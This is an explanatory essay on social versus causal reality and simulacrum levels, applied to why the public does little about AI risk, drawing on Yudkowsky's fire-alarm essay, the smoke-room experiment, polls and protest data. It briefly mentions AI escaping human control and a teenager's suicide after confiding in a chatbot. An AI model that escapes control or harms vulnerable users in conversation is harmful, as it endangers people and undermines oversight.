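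Hoffman and Taylor first presented the levels as a decline, with each further from the truth than the last. In *Simulacra and Subjectivity*, Hoffman argues that this hides how much level 1 has in common with level 3, and level 2 with level 4. People speak sincerely about facts at level 1 and about relationships at level 3. What they say is part of how they understand the world, so they become disoriented when that understanding breaks down. A person at level 1 is confused by a false statement, much as a baby is confused when an object seems to vanish. A person at level 3 is confused by losing an identity or relationship they depend on, as when someone forced to retire doesn't know what to do with themselves. People at levels 2 and 4 treat facts and relationships, respectively, as things to manipulate from the outside.

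A commenter on Hoffman's post had other names for the four levels: "causal reality and its metagame, and social reality and its metagame". A metagame is a game that people play with the rules or moves of another game. The names turn Bloom's pair into a grid:

| | Sincere | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (causal reality) | Level 1: warning of a real lion | Level 2: using a lion story to keep the food |
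| Relationships (social reality) | Level 3: standing with those who won't cross | Level 4: taking that side for advantage |

Bloom's pair has no equivalent of the second column. His shopper in the social frame asks whether Vibrams fit their "identity and social strategy", but identity belongs at level 3 and strategy is closer to level 4. The difference matters for his argument about aging. People who accept death because everyone they know accepts it are sincere and gain no advantage from doing so. Bloom described a different behavior when he told the commenter that people in social reality mostly look after their own position, and evidence that people do one is not evidence that they do the other.

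The grid also shows that people can use the causal frame and still be dishonest. The liar at level 2 knows where the food is, predicts how the others will react and acts on the prediction. Someone at level 4 could similarly be reasoning causally about social life, though LessWrong writers disagree about this. Some define level 4 simply as willingness to lie about one's loyalties, while others think that people at that level can no longer plan long-term about the physical world. Simulacrum levels match Bloom's frames only roughly, because the levels classify what people say, and his frames also cover choices that nobody talks about.

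In a note added to Hoffman's post, Davis describes how level 1 looks to people who don't believe in any reality beyond the social one. If someone tells them that God doesn't exist, they interpret it as an attempt to weaken the coalition of believers and give its goods to the atheists. Bloom similarly claims that a person in the social frame may be unable to recognize a sincere interest in life extension. In terms of the grid, such a person mistakes a level 1 statement for a level 4 move.

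### Which name to use

The LessWrong post *“Objective vs Social Reality” vs “Simulacra 1/3”* argues that the numbered levels have terrible names, and that writers bring them up when they only mean the difference between physical and social reality. It considers the levels useful for discussing how people's relation to reality differs or changes over time. Otherwise, it argues, "social reality" is a good term that readers can understand without explanation.

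One commenter agreed about the names but thought "social reality" leaves out part of what level 3 implies. At level 3, people play a coordination game, in which everyone does best by making compatible choices. They signal mostly by implication and use the physical world only as a source of symbols. Neither side has a reason to deceive the other, since both want the message to be understood as intended. The commenter admitted that "level 3" might not reliably convey all this either. Someone replied by suggesting "Honest Social Reality" for level 3 and "Manipulative Social Reality" for level 4, which keeps the contrast between the columns of the grid and needs less jargon.

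Those names are easier to understand, but the coordination game shows when following other people is the right thing to do. Davis describes such games as pure level 3, where the only right answer is the one that fits everybody else's choice. For example, a driver deciding which side of the road to use is right to copy the other drivers. Hoffman likewise thinks that level 3 is natural in some parts of life, such as the body language people use to stay in rhythm with each other, and a degraded form of level 1 in others. The answer to whether medicine can slow aging does not depend on what anyone else chooses, but deciding whether to join a campaign for the research is partly a coordination problem, as with Granovetter's rioters. A person could therefore sensibly wait for others to join without taking their silence as proof that no cure is possible.

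## Public reactions to AI risk

Bloom was puzzled that few people do anything about aging, even though it threatens everyone's relatives. The same is true of AI risk, the risk that advanced AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Applied to AI, his distinction predicts that people will often find no fault in the argument for the risk but won't act on it until others like them do. Chivers similarly accepted the reasoning about AI but went on picturing an ordinary life for his children.

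Writers on AI risk do not seem to have cited Bloom's post by name, but several reached a similar idea independently. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that many people have no real model of the world: "They believe what their friends believe, or what has good epistemic vibes." The best-known version of the idea appeared two years before Bloom's post.

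### No fire alarm

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He notes that people who hesitate when they see smoke will leave a building when an alarm rings. Yet he considers smoke coming from under a door better evidence of a fire, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding an actual fire. In his view, people leave because everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for going outside. People who hesitate over smoke believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, but he thinks they are really worried that others see the situation differently.

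Yudkowsky expected that no event would do the same for AGI, because people could always dispute what a sign of progress meant. When DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, for example, skeptics could reply that Go was easier than it had looked. Even insiders can miss what is coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. On this view, anyone who waits to work on AI safety until the danger is obvious to everyone will never start.

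Yudkowsky suspected that social pressure also shapes what experts predict. At one conference, he heard a panel of famous researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples, one of which was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. He concluded that their confidence had not come from any model of future progress.

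He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked about occupations collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Those asked about every *task* said 44 years. Yudkowsky attributes the gap to people giving socially desirable answers to a question they can't answer. A commenter suggested instead that the first group had already given dates for several particular jobs, so they may have put "all occupations" much later to stay consistent.

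### The smoke-filled room

The essay relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a small room while the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror. After a few minutes, the experimenters began pumping white smoke through a vent in the wall.

| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
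| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students, none of whom knew about the smoke | 38% of groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, regardless of what the others did, someone would report it in more than 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). But someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, and only one of the 24 students did so in the first four minutes.

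Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking on the others, who are also trying to look calm. *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier LessWrong essay on the same experiment, also mentions diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes someone else will step up first. This could happen even if nobody misjudged what the others think. Someone worried about AI could similarly leave the problem to governments and researchers.

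The students' own accounts fit Bloom's idea better than Yudkowsky's. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, quotes the original paper, which reports that the students who had not reported the smoke all said they had rejected the idea that it was a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapor, and two believed it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room. If we believe them, the others' calm changed what they thought was happening, not just what they dared to do about it. This is close to Bloom's claim that some options never seem real to people in the social frame. But the students may have been embarrassed to admit that they had suspected a fire and sat still.

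### Caution without an alarm

Grace accepts that people hold back because they don't want to look frightened, but she doubts that they need an alarm to get moving. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. She thinks real alarms mostly work in other ways. They wake people up, they make an unbearable noise, and in a school or dormitory, someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. They also give cautious people something to point to besides their own judgment.

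Outside the laboratory, she cites several risks that people took seriously without any single alarm. Worry about the ozone layer began with small groups, and several countries banned the chemicals responsible after the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory in 1976. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, started with a few people who disliked certain experiments. It grew until scientists held a conference at Asilomar, although some of them kept objecting until the end. Climate change and Covid each prompted a great deal of caution, even though people never all agreed.

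Grace compares the spread of concern about AI risk to what happens when someone in a house smells smoke. One person asks casually whether anyone else can smell it, another says yes, and somebody goes to look. This resembles Granovetter's threshold model, except that people become more convinced as well as more willing to act. One commenter replied that the lack of alarms is the problem, and that Covid and Chernobyl show how badly people coordinate without an alarm. Grace's examples show that concern can spread gradually, but not that it spreads fast enough.

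Grace also questions whether the experiment is about fear. Three people have more information than one, so a group that stays put may be judging better, or people on their own may be too jumpy. People may also dislike doing anything conspicuous that the group isn't doing. Grace would find it just as hard to wear a cape in public, or to leave a room because hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, though neither would make her look scared.

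Another of Grace's explanations is that walking out invites the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. Suppose someone announces that they are going outside because they are unreasonably cautious. This should make leaving harder if, as in Yudkowsky's account, they were afraid of looking frightened. Grace's intuition is that it makes leaving easier, which fits her explanation because they have told the others not to follow.

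### What people say about AI

Many people already say they dislike AI. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly as a result. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Since people are already worried about AI, Bloom's distinction can at most explain why so little action follows and why they worry about some AI harms much more than others.

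AI still ranks low when people compare it with other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Transformer reported that extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

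Accounts conflict on whether public concern about losing control of AI is changing. Trippenbach and colleagues write that around 60% of people say they are concerned and that this share has held steady, citing Seismic's survey among others. But according to another account of Seismic's research, concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Different questions might explain the gap, but we can't tell from these figures whether the public has become more or less afraid.

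These polls ask people about their own views, but Bloom's explanation depends on what people think others feel. A study of climate policy measured both. In 2022, the psychologists Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that people's average estimate of that support was only 37% to 43%. They called this a "false social reality", apparently independently of Bloom. A similar study of AI risk would be the most direct test of his idea. If people underestimate how worried others are, publishing the true figures might prompt some of them to act. We can't assume that people underestimate this worry, because Pew's respondents overestimated how many others wanted life extension.

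### What moves people to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements, reported a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about one of several harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores seem to be relative to each other, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

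Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme. Unlike the other team, they found that jobs and children were the strongest themes.

Bloom could say that extinction does badly because readers know nobody who campaigns about it but have all met environmentalists. It is harder to explain this way why job losses scored far below environmental harms. Job losses are the first AI harm people mention in many surveys, so readers have probably heard plenty of people like them worry about jobs. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, without needing a crowd around them. But signing a petition takes little effort, so it is a weak test of whether someone would stand up in a smoky room.

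Protests about extinction have been small. In February 2026, PauseAI, an international group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest so far, in London. In March, according to Transformer, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to oppose the AI race. Around the same time, a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a march, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But across the United States, more than 800 local groups are now fighting data centers, and in 2025 they and other local opponents held up over $156 billion of construction.

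The data center campaigns meet almost all the conditions in Bloom's account. Neighbors can see each other sign, and they judge each other's opinions. But these campaigns also involve a visible building site, higher electricity bills and a local council that can reject the project, so we can't tell from their success which of these factors matters most.

### Other reasons for inaction

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a poor message for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. The first reason would also apply to aging, since someone who can't bear to think about death will neither demand a cure for aging nor dwell on extinction, whatever other people do. But the threat of mass death has moved the public before. Trippenbach and colleagues say *The Day After*,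 a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected both opinion and policy because many people then still remembered bombed cities. If so, the main obstacle with AI is that nobody has experienced anything like it.

It's also hard to know what to do about AI risk, just as Hoffman argued it is with aging. A resident can ask a council to reject a data center, but a passerby has no obvious way to act on demands like the one Transformer describes, that AI companies commit to a pause if all the others do too. John Sherman, who runs a group called the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task isn't to persuade people that superintelligence is bad: "It's about persuading people that they can make a difference." Even people who think entirely in terms of effects would need to be persuaded of that.

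Others may distrust the people giving the warnings. Transformer describes them as a small, insular community with close ties to the companies they warn about. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, we might think something had gone wrong. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust the community's stated motives, which often lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power. Someone who discounts a warning for this reason is asking how reliable its source is, which is a causal question by Bloom's standards.

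The simplest explanation is that people haven't heard the argument. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most laypeople and policymakers don't know about AGI or extinction risk, and that AI policy organizations wrongly act as if persuasion were the main obstacle. He designed a campaign for the advocacy group ControlAI, whose team of three has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. In experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe. Both results suggest that information matters. But a politician who sees a hundred colleagues on a list of supporters also learns that it is safe to join them, so ControlAI's success also fits Yudkowsky's account.

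PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* reports that most people first respond to AI risk with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after they have thought about it for a long time. These reactions are hard to reconcile with the polite listener in Bloom's example.

Finally, people may have considered the risk and judged it to be small. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which both experts and the public thought an AI catastrophe unlikely. But Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would destroy the world or do something equally bad, a figure that should disturb anyone who defers to experts, as Alexander does on ancient history. One of Grace's commenters objected that accepting a 5% chance isn't the same as taking a risk seriously. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements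 in ML* attributes the researchers' own inaction less to confident beliefs that AI will go well than to a vague sense that things go well by default, and that nothing need change without overwhelming evidence. Like Bloom's social builder, who never weighed the merits of stone, people with that attitude haven't weighed the risk and rejected it.

### Whose social reality?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks the LessWrong community underestimates everybody else. He has discussed AI risk with Uber drivers, academics and people at public events, and says that they understand it easily. He gives them the simple argument that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. Critch suspects that the community's low opinion of outsiders has led it to plan more drastic actions than it would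 if it expected reasonable help from them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that outsiders can recognize the risk, but that many of them then start working to make AI more capable. Another commenter thought that most people who seem convinced change what they profess more than what they expect to happen. That commenter was especially struck by AI researchers who say their field has a substantial chance of killing everyone, yet carry on with their work. This is close to what Bloom's distinction predicts, except that these people are scientists, who Bloom says have to use the causal frame in their jobs. Some may believe that their own research makes AI safer, or that quitting would change nothing.

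Jessica Taylor, who had also worked at MIRI, argued in her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that social and political pressures were making people predict AGI too soon. Researchers who promise quick results get more money, as when the Human Brain Project received 1.3 billion euros after its founder had predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. Critics can be shunned. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the AI research of the 1960s, recalled that colleagues in the field "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Taylor mostly meant self-deception, not conscious lying. In Bloom's terms, she was saying that a group proud of its causal reasoning had a social reality of its own.

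One commenter objected that most of the people they knew who predicted AGI soon worked for nonprofits, so the profit motive explained little. Davis sympathized with Taylor at the time, but in 2023, after seeing what systems such as GPT-3 could do, he wrote that the people with short timelines had had better intuitions than she gave them credit for. The incentives she described may have been real, but they didn't make the predictions wrong. Her charge was also about when AGI would arrive, and an AI that escaped human control would be dangerous no matter when it was built.

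### When the developers say it

Yudkowsky expected prominent researchers to go on reassuring people until very late, but some leaders of the field now warn of the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a Center for AI Safety statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Grace had suggested that a famous person's warning might work more like a fire alarm than any technical advance would, because someone other than the listener takes responsibility for the judgment.

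There is little sign that public concern has followed. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches measure curiosity rather than fear, but Bloom would expect this contrast, since most people have more in common with a grieving family than with the head of an AI company. People may also distrust warnings from those who keep building the technology they warn about.
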